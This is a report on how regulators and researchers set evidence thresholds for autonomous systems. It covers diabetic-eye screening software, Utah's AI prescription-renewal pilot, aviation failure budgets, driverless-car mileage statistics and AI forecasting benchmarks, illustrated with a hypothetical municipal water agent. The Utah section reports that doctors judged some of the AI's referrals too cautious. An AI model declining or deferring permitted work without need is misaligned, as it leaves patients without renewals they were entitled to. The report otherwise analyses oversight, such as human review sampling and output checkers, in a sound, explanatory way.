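To measure stability, IDx put 24 of the patients through the whole procedure ten times each, with three operators and two cameras. Five of the 240 sets of pictures, all from one person, were unusable. Among the other 235, only one result differed from the rest of that patient's results, which gives the published agreement of 99.6 per cent. But because the tests covered only 24 people, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the share of people who would get inconsistent results is about 18 per cent. The FDA now requires makers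 of this type of device to justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent.

High stability also weakens part of the FDA's argument about missed cases. If the software gives the same answer nine or ten times out of ten, a patient it misses today would probably get the same wrong answer tomorrow. Next year's screening helps mainly because the disease will have advanced to a stage the software detects more reliably. That is plausible for this disease, since the software flagged every patient above a certain grade of severity.

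The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of eye disease, and only pictures from one model of camera. Eleven patients in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software cleared six of them because it detects only diabetic disease. The FDA therefore required a warning that the system does not screen for glaucoma. It also required a protocol stating how large a software change must be to require a new submission.

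### Evidence since the authorisation

Much of the later evidence concerns use rather than accuracy. The manufacturer reports deployment in over 1,000 clinics and accepts liability by contract, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 per cent. Completing screening means getting a result, which could still be wrong. The same paper reports a large accuracy test of a different system, EyeArt, which found 95.7 per cent of the disease that warranted referral in 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England.

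When the FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR in 2022, the accuracy figures came from running it on images from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports a sensitivity of 87.7 per cent and a specificity of 90.1 per cent. Reusing old images is a reasonable way to check that an update has not made the software worse, but it doesn't show how the software performs on patients who have come to the clinics since 2017. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the manufacturer ran at eight practices in 2023 for a successor that uses a cheaper handheld camera.

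### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has let a company gather the evidence on real patients, with doctors checking every decision at first. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI products. In October 2025, the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the signed text.

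A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks the prescription against an outside database, then asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, which range from vitamin D to blood thinners and flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats.

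Doctors' involvement declines in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Doctronic must report monthly on how many requests the system approved and refused, how often doctors agreed with each kind of decision, and any complaints. It must also report any harm to a patient that it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

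The agreement uses the rate at which doctors agree with the system as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) later added a condition that the system must show "consistent safety" before the second phase begins, but it set no numerical threshold for that either.

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites a study by the company's own researchers in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's leading diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent of cases, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription.

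The pilot's own results are lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, after five months, the system had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. The system referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, who considered the referral appropriate in 69 per cent of them and too cautious in the rest. Across both kinds of decision, the first doctor agreed with the system about 85 per cent of the time.

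A higher figure, 97 per cent, is the share of recommended renewals that either the first doctor or a second one considered appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the approvals and objected to one in twenty, both doctors would have accepted about 86 per cent of the recommended renewals.

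The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new drug, the reviewer might not have known there was anything to ask about. The laboratory test of IDx-DR had the same weakness. A fairer check would give the reviewer the patient's full medical record or a fresh interview. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to existing records. Slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board include tighter record requirements, outside validation of Doctronic's data and the removal of one drug from the list.

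On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians (ACP) has also written to the board's chair, arguing that renewals are often more complex than they look, because a doctor may need to weigh laboratory results, other illnesses and whether the patient is taking the drug as prescribed. If the ACP is right, a second doctor's opinion is a much less certain reference answer than a graded photograph.

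About three months into the pilot, the state reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that Doctronic had graded the disagreements between the system and its doctors as posing at most "minor-to-moderate" risk (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet. In August the pilot was still in its first phase, so the system had not renewed a prescription on its own authority.

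The programme has grown nonetheless. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state had pilots with three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) and that two large health systems had signed on.

### What 250 reviewed cases can show

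A review of 250 cases is likely to find common errors. If the system made a serious mistake in one renewal in fifty, doctors who recognised every mistake would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If they saw none, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the rate of serious mistakes would be about 1.2 per cent. But the agreement counts patients, including those the system passes to a doctor. If each patient asked for one renewal and the system approved 72 per cent of them, the doctors would have checked only 180 approvals, and the bound would rise to about 1.7 per cent.

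Rare errors would probably go undetected. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 renewals has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing among 250 renewals and a 12 per cent chance of appearing among the 1,250 that the first two phases cover. Monthly sampling is no better. At 1,000 renewals a month, a 5 per cent sample is 50 cases, and a mistake that happens once in 1,000 renewals has about a 5 per cent chance of being among them. Some harm appears weeks after the patient takes the drug, so no review of the decision would reveal it.

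The 250 reviewed patients also have to cover 192 drugs. Even if every drug were equally common and each patient renewed one, about 52 drugs would be expected to have no reviewed case. In practice, common drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol would probably dominate, and doctors might never review a flecainide renewal. The signed agreement has only the single count of 250 patients, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter rule of 250 reviews in each class of medication. The drug list has nine classes, so that rule would require 2,250 reviews, and the bound of 1.2 per cent would apply to each class separately.

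It is also unclear how many cases will be reviewed in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10 per cent sample, whereas the agreement requires review of all 1,000 patients. The state can amend the plan in writing, so both accounts may have been accurate when they appeared. If reviewers find no errors, checking 1,000 cases gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the error rate, while checking 100 gives an upper bound of 3 per cent.

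The number 250 does not seem to come from an estimate of risk. Utah used it again in its agreement with Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Legion's system must pass a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. There is no obvious reason why it should need the same amount of checking as a system that renews blood-pressure tablets.

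A fixed count is useful only if the system stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. If it approved all of those cases, its coverage would rise from 72 to about 81 per cent. The system had originally declined to decide these cases, and the earlier reviews would contain no renewals by the tuned version. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state is in no hurry for this change. It also quotes the Stanford researcher Michelle Mello on the danger of vendors altering a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received. A simple remedy would be to restart the count after any change that affects which renewals the system approves.

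### What strategy lacks

Both systems repeatedly make one narrow kind of decision, and an examiner can get a reference answer soon afterwards. The IDx-DR trial enrolled 198 patients with the disease in about seven months, whereas the water agent makes only about five strategic decisions a year.

The city could still copy Utah's measure of agreement by asking a panel of experienced water managers whether they would have signed the ten-year contract, and counting how often they sided with the agent. High agreement would show that the agent decides as experienced managers do, which is worth knowing, but the managers might be wrong as well. The readers in Wisconsin had better pictures than the software did, whereas the panel would have no better information than the agent about next winter's rain or the neighbours' plans. A mistaken contract would also last ten years, while a renewal in Utah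 runs for at most 90 days and a patient whom IDx-DR misses can take the test again next year.

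## Aircraft and driverless cars: a risk budget and a human comparator

Losing an aircraft's flight controls is usually fatal, so aviation regulators set a risk budget. They decide how much harm to tolerate in total and give each possible cause a share. Regulators of driverless cars mostly compare the car with a human driver.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Under American and European rules, any failure condition that would normally destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of faults produced it. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, derives the limit as follows:

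| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes | 1 per million flight hours | Historical record, rounded |
| Share caused by the aircraft's systems | 10% | Historical record, roughly estimated |
| Limit for all system failures in a new design | 1 per 10 million hours | Policy that new aircraft should be no worse than old ones |
| Number of possible catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | Assumption |
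| Limit for each condition | 1 per billion hours | Equal division |

Only the first two rows contain data. EASA states that the number of failure conditions was "assumed, arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended rate of catastrophic failures. Dividing the budget equally among the conditions is also a convention. Making one failure a hundred times rarer might be cheap, while making another twice as rare might be very expensive. A budget that let designers trade between the two could reach the same total for less money.

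The figures date from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the British first set a limit of one in ten million hours for all catastrophic failures together. Checking that limit by adding up the probability of every hazard was onerous, so they assumed a hundred failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable.

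Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. The limit is about one in ten million hours for a hazardous failure, which might kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for a major one, which might injure some. As in the cost rule for the water agent, a larger loss means a lower tolerable error rate. The factor of a hundred between levels makes a tidy scale, but nobody seems to have calculated whether a catastrophic failure is a hundred times worse than a hazardous one.

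Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a failure with a rate of one in a billion per flight hour has about a 10 per cent chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies roughly nine hours of flying a day for each aircraft. If all hundred conditions were at their limits, the same fleet should expect about ten catastrophic failures. The FAA says its values are not accident-rate goals, and it does not accept the number alone as proof of compliance if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

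### Why testing cannot confirm the rate

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long a reliability test would take. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as the regulators' limit of one failure per billion hours. Software that just met their target would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. At the regulators' limit, a 95 per cent confidence bound requires about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 10,000 copies 34 years.

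Fixing faults as they appear does not improve reliability enough. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command-and-control system whose engineers repaired each fault they found. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose about 3.7-fold, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. Common faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and would rarely have caused a failure. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

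Strategic decisions are rare, so a system that makes them could be tested quickly, but checking its answers would be hard. Butler and Finelli point out that a system with few inputs needs few test inputs. If a system received one input a month and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test would last only 16 days. To qualify its water agent this way, a city would have to determine whether the agent was right in about 14 million simulated decisions. For a ten-year contract, that requires a simulator that correctly predicts how farmers and neighbours would have responded and what the weather would have been.

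In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test set-up, and its judgements of whether the system behaved correctly, can be trusted. For the water agent, this doubt would be much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

### Redundancy, analysis and process

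The first safeguard in aviation is to design aircraft that survive failures. Under the European and American rules, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. An aircraft therefore has several hydraulic systems or flight computers, and engineers calculate the chance that enough of them will fail together to cause a catastrophe. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. Testers can measure each part's failure rate, so they don't have to observe the combined failure.

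The calculation must also cover failures that nobody notices. In a worked example from the FAA, a hidden fault and a visible one together have a probability of one in a billion, yet the design does not comply. The hidden fault occurs four times in a million hours and can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already present is 4 in 1,000, and the rule allows at most 1 in 1,000. Inspecting the part every 250 hours would reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000. The rule stops a designer from using a very reliable main system to make up for a backup that may already be broken.

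Multiplying probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for worn-out parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but a doubtful one for design mistakes. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version is wrong on one input in a million, and the aircraft acts on the majority answer. With one input a second and independent errors, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours. If the three versions always went wrong on the same inputs, the system would fail about once every 278 hours, as often as a single version.

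Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. More testing could refute independence but couldn't establish it at the required level. If coincident failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would have about a 92 per cent chance of producing none.

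The FAA explains that exhaustively testing complex software may be impossible, because it has too many states to test or nobody can identify them all. Regulators therefore rely on evidence about how engineers built the software, an approach they call development assurance. The engineers write down what the software must do, check that those requirements are complete, and verify that the design meets them. The worse a malfunction could be, the more rigorous this process has to be.

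Littlewood and Strigini criticized this answer in 2011. Regulators demanded an extremely low failure rate, could not confirm it, and accepted a different kind of evidence. There was little hard evidence on how much the recommended practices reduced failures, and engineers did not collect figures on how often a property they had "proved" turned out to be false. They argued that a regulator could instead set a less stringent requirement for a system's early years and openly defend it as a political choice about acceptable risk.

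The aviation industry's best defence of its numerical thresholds is its safety record, which the FAA cites as a reason to keep them. The record is good evidence for the whole regime of conservative design, trained crews, maintenance and accident investigation, but weaker evidence for any one part of it. It also took decades of flying to accumulate, and a new kind of system has no such record.

### What changes when the system learns

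Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development is evidence that a program may contain no faults, but not direct evidence that it fails at some particular low rate. An examiner could reasonably judge that a short, simple program has a fair chance of being perfect. The same argument can't be made for a neural network that gets 2 per cent of its test images wrong, because it is already known to be imperfect.

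The process is also harder to apply to a trained network. An engineer can usually trace a requirement such as "warn the crew when fuel is low" to the lines of code that carry it out. A network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and part of its specification is implicit in the choice of training examples. Redundancy is also less effective, because three networks trained on similar data may all misread the same unusual runway, just as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs.

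Containment is more promising. A simple conventional program can check a network's output and override anything outside fixed limits, so the safety argument rests mostly on the checker. The city could limit how far its agent opens a gate in this way. A checker for strategic decisions is much harder to build. It could refuse any contract above a certain sum, but recognising a bad contract below that sum takes most of the judgement the agent was meant to supply.

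The EU aviation safety agency is regulating AI cautiously. Its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*, published in November 2025, covers systems trained by supervised and unsupervised learning that assist people or work in a team with them. It leaves for later the more autonomous systems at the top of the agency's scale, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. An agent that made strategic decisions alone would therefore fall outside the proposal, and one trained by reinforcement learning would be excluded on both grounds.

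### How many miles would prove a car safe

Driverless cars have an easier target because human drivers have so many accidents. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to estimate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they are safe. It assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, or about 22 million miles a year.

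| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Their death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| A death rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 |

The first row is the 3/n rule applied to miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. As with the water agent's error-free test, a car twice as safe as it needed to be would usually fail. The third row is much larger because distinguishing a rate of 0.87 from 1.09 requires data on many deaths. Its mileage is also set to give a car that really is 20 per cent safer an 80 per cent chance of passing.

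Injuries are easier to study because they are more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock put them at 77 per 100 million miles, about seventy times the rate of deaths, so the same tests need about one seventieth of the distance. Showing that the cars match the human injury rate would take 3.9 million miles without an injury. They concluded that test driving could not settle the question of deaths before the cars went on sale, and that developers and regulators would also need other methods.

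### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven far enough to test some of these claims. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars were in 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death (95 per cent interval 39 to 99 per cent). They were in 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (interval 87 to 99 per cent).

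Even the bottom of the wider interval is a substantial improvement. The paper's lead authors work for Waymo, but American companies have to report such crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the raw count. The human figures are less certain because many minor crashes never reach the police, and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. This matters less for serious injuries, which are harder to leave unreported.

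The paper also counts crashes regardless of who caused them. If a speeding driver hits a stationary Waymo taxi, the crash counts toward Waymo's crash rate. This is fair as long as the human figures include the same kind of crash, and it avoids arguments about blame. But the measured rate then partly reflects how other people drive.

A distance of 56.7 million miles is still too short to show that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance at Kalra and Paddock's rate. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car, the upper confidence bound would be 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, almost five times the human rate. Waymo has driven much further since, but it has also changed its software and expanded to new places, so pooling all the miles assumes that the older ones are still informative about the current car.

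Deaths may well fall in step with serious injuries, since many fatal crashes are ordinary crashes at higher speed, and replacing drivers who drink or text should prevent a lot of them. But a driverless car can also fail in ways that no human driver would. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi in San Francisco run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, which is supposed to be the safe response when a driverless car is in trouble. A rare failure of this kind could add deaths without much effect on the injury figures.

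### Which human driver

A driverless car can be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or sixteen years old. Drunk driving is involved in about 30 per cent of American road deaths. If drunk drivers cover a negligible share of the miles, excluding them lowers the death rate from 1.09 to about 0.76 per 100 million miles. A driverless car 20 per cent safer than average would have a rate of 0.87, which is about 14 per cent higher than the rate for sober drivers.

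The right comparison depends on which drivers the car replaces. If it takes home people who would otherwise have driven drunk, it could save lives even if it were somewhat worse than the average driver. If it replaces professional taxi drivers in daylight, it should have to be safer than they are. A regulator that approves a car for everyone can't know beforehand what mix of drivers it will replace.

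Britain has chosen a stricter comparator than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The Act sets no numerical threshold for either aim. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

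The phrase resembles the test for careless driving in British law, which is whether someone drove below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that test to one person's conduct on one occasion, so it does not define a group of people whose crashes a statistician could count. Even a careful driver has careless moments, so a crash rate for drivers who are always careful would have to come from a model.

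The United Nations has produced such a model for one task. *UN Regulation No. 157*, which took effect in 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, describes how a competent driver responds when another car cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 19 metres before the brakes come on. The automated system must avoid any cut-in collision that this modelled driver would have avoided.

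The regulation's driver model gives the examiner a reference answer for every test case, which a national crash rate cannot do, but it covers only what someone has thought to model. It includes a reaction time, for example, but does not predict whether a child will follow a ball into the road. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general. The draft relies more on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of the cars in use.

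A city looking for a human comparator would face the same choice. It could use the average performance of water managers, but that average includes negligent ones. Or a panel could describe what a careful and competent manager would do in a given drought, as the UN regulation does for a driver when another car cuts in, but only for droughts the panel had anticipated.

### When the two standards disagree

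The same system can fail an absolute limit and pass a comparison with humans. At 25 miles an hour, human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 27 deaths per 100 million hours. A driverless car that was twice as safe would cause about 14. Aviation's risk budget for all the systems on an aircraft is ten catastrophic accidents per 100 million hours. The car would exceed that limit, even though replacing human drivers with it would halve road deaths.

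The reverse can happen too. Suppose pilots performing some task lost one aircraft every 20 million hours, and an automatic system that replaced them lost one every 10 million. The system would be within the risk budget but would double the losses.

The standard for driverless cars rises when human drivers become safer, for example because ordinary cars get better automatic brakes, whereas the aircraft limit of one in a billion per hour has not changed since Concorde. Neither standard limits total harm. If driverless taxis were twice as safe per mile and so cheap that people travelled twice as far, the number of deaths would stay the same. Only a cap on total harm, or on the size of the fleet, would fix this.

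Aviation's risk budget also began as a comparison, with the accident record of older aircraft. A regulator then fixed the result and divided it up. A human comparator is the better choice where people already do the job and their errors are frequent enough to measure, as in driving. A risk budget makes more sense where failure would be intolerable even if people fail just as often, or where nobody does the job now.

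The city could decide to tolerate one severe water shortage in a hundred years and allot a tenth of that risk, or one shortage in a thousand years, to its water agent's decisions. It could never test the agent enough to confirm that rate. But it could borrow aviation's rule that no single failure should be catastrophic, and keep ninety days of water behind a gate that the agent can't open. An engineer can check the level of that reserve every morning without judging the agent's strategy.

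## Forecasting tests and business trials as evidence of strategic judgement

Forecasting is the easiest part of strategic judgement to test. Before the city's water agent signs a ten-year contract, it has to estimate how much rain will fall and what the neighbouring district will charge. The agent might make only five strategic decisions a year, but an examiner can ask it hundreds of forecasting questions and mark most of the answers within months. The best AI systems now do about as well on such questions as the best human forecasters. But strategy also means choosing what to do, and AI agents that have run small businesses have been much less impressive.

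### Brier scores and calibration

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the agent gives a dry month a probability of 80 per cent and the month is dry, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the month is wet, it scores 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time gives 0.25. Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence should expect worse scores. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent should expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for claiming 90 per cent.

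A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply, so that those given 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose 20 months in 100 are dry. An agent that gives a 20 per cent chance of a dry month every time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which months are more likely to be dry. Its Brier score, on which lower is better, is 0.16. Another agent gives 80 per cent for 20 of the months, of which 16 are dry, and 5 per cent for the other 80, of which four are dry. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.07.

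An agent can also get a low score because the questions were easy. Suppose an examiner asks 90 questions like whether the main reservoir will be empty tomorrow, and ten about next winter's rain. If the agent gives each of the 90 unlikely events a 1 per cent chance, none of them happens, and it answers 50 per cent to every question about the winter, it scores 0.025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting, scored 0.081 on a benchmark called ForecastBench. The agent's score is much better, though it knows nothing about next winter. Scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, or after a correction for difficulty.

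### AI systems against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. The benchmark generates some questions automatically from data such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The human baseline dates from 2024 and covers 200 questions, of which each participant answered 20, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025).

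When superforecasters scored 0.081, the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. By early 2026 the gap had narrowed to 0.017. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often concern one-off events.

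AI parity with superforecasters is probable but not established. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind are between 14 and 16 per cent. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence of parity than showing that any difference is small. A city that wanted a forecaster as good as the experts would need to set the largest shortfall it could accept and rule out anything worse, as the IDx-DR trial had to rule out a sensitivity of 75 per cent.

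The comparison also depends heavily on the correction for difficulty, because the latest models and the original superforecasters answered entirely different questions. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 200 questions could be off by about 0.02 either way, which is more than the gap at the start of 2026. The correction should remove some of that noise, but it can add other errors.

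Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that has not been updated since 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the superforecasters' reputation, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. A reader of the Institute's earlier report complained that the benchmark was biased against the AI, because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. That complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which is a crowd of models.

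Forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions are also given the current market price, so an agent could copy it and do well without any judgement. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Matching a market is an achievement, but no market exists for what the neighbouring district will charge the city in eight years, so the water agent would have to forecast that charge without a price set by thousands of traders.

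AI systems have improved just as fast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February 2026, its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, and it projected that AI systems would overtake them in mid-2027. On 5 September an AI system won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. If one entrant in ten had been an AI system no better than the human entrants, the chance of AI systems taking three or more of the top five places would have been less than 1 per cent.

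The cup results are therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but a ranking does not show the margin of victory, and the strongest human forecasters may not have entered. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes recent tournament successes as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring cup, and so has no obvious motive to play down these successes.

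Direct comparisons with professionals have also used few questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting* describes Metaculus contests in which about ten experts and a combination of the best AI systems answered around 100 questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another AI system, counted only 48 Metaculus questions that allowed a comparison with people. According to the report, some questions, such as those about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, also have little bearing on any decision.

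### Leaked answers

A language model that has read about an event can answer a forecasting question about it from memory, a problem known as leakage. *ForecastBench* (2024) avoids this by using only questions whose answers are unknown when a system submits its forecasts. The Metaculus Cup also asks about future events. Leakage is therefore a poor explanation for the 2026 results.

Leaked information is a bigger worry when developers test a system on old questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, reports that AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. The developers found leaked information in 1.65 per cent of its search results, but a question can involve many searches, so the share of questions affected could be higher. If leaks gave away the answers to 3 per cent of questions, they would account for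 the whole difference. The developers also tried the system on 64 live markets in August 2025, but said this was too few to distinguish its performance from that of the market consensus.

### Outcomes that come too late

A system takes 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard and the Metaculus Cup lasts a season, but the city's water contract lasts ten years. Skilled forecasters can see further ahead than others, but not by years. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from ones that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

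The city could break the agent's ten-year forecast into parts that can be checked sooner, such as next spring's water price, the number of new homes connected within a year and the next season's demand from the farms. If the agent got these wrong, the city would have good reason to distrust the ten-year forecast. The city would learn less from correct predictions, because the developments most likely to ruin a ten-year contract, such as a new water law or a large factory upstream, may show no sign in the first year.

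Past events are a poor test of how well an AI system's accuracy on short forecasts predicts its accuracy on long ones, because the model may already know the outcomes. If an examiner gave it only the information available in 2010 and marked its forecasts for 2020, the model would still have read about that decade during training. A model trained only on text from before 2010 would avoid this problem, but it would be a different and probably weaker forecaster than the one the city wanted to use. People made their old forecasts without knowing the outcomes, so those forecasts are better evidence of how accuracy declines as the forecast period lengthens, although an AI system's accuracy may decline differently.

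### Predicting the effects of an action

A strategist needs to know what each choice would cause, and even perfect predictions of events may not reveal this. Suppose a city has 20 dry years and 80 wet years in every 100, and it buys extra water in 18 of the dry years and two of the wet ones. Shortages never happen in wet years. In a dry year, the chance of a shortage is 60 per cent if the city doesn't buy extra water and 30 per cent if it does.

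| | Years | Expected shortages | Shortage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| City buys water | 20 | 5.4 | 27% |
| City does not buy | 80 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

An agent that knew only whether the city had bought water would predict a shortage rate of 27 per cent after a purchase and 1.5 per cent otherwise, and these forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. Anyone who took them as advice would stop buying water, which would double the chance of a shortage in dry years.

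AI forecasters have also struggled with conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters. Causal forecasts are even harder to score, because the city sees only the results of the choice it makes and can never check the agent's prediction about the contract it turned down.

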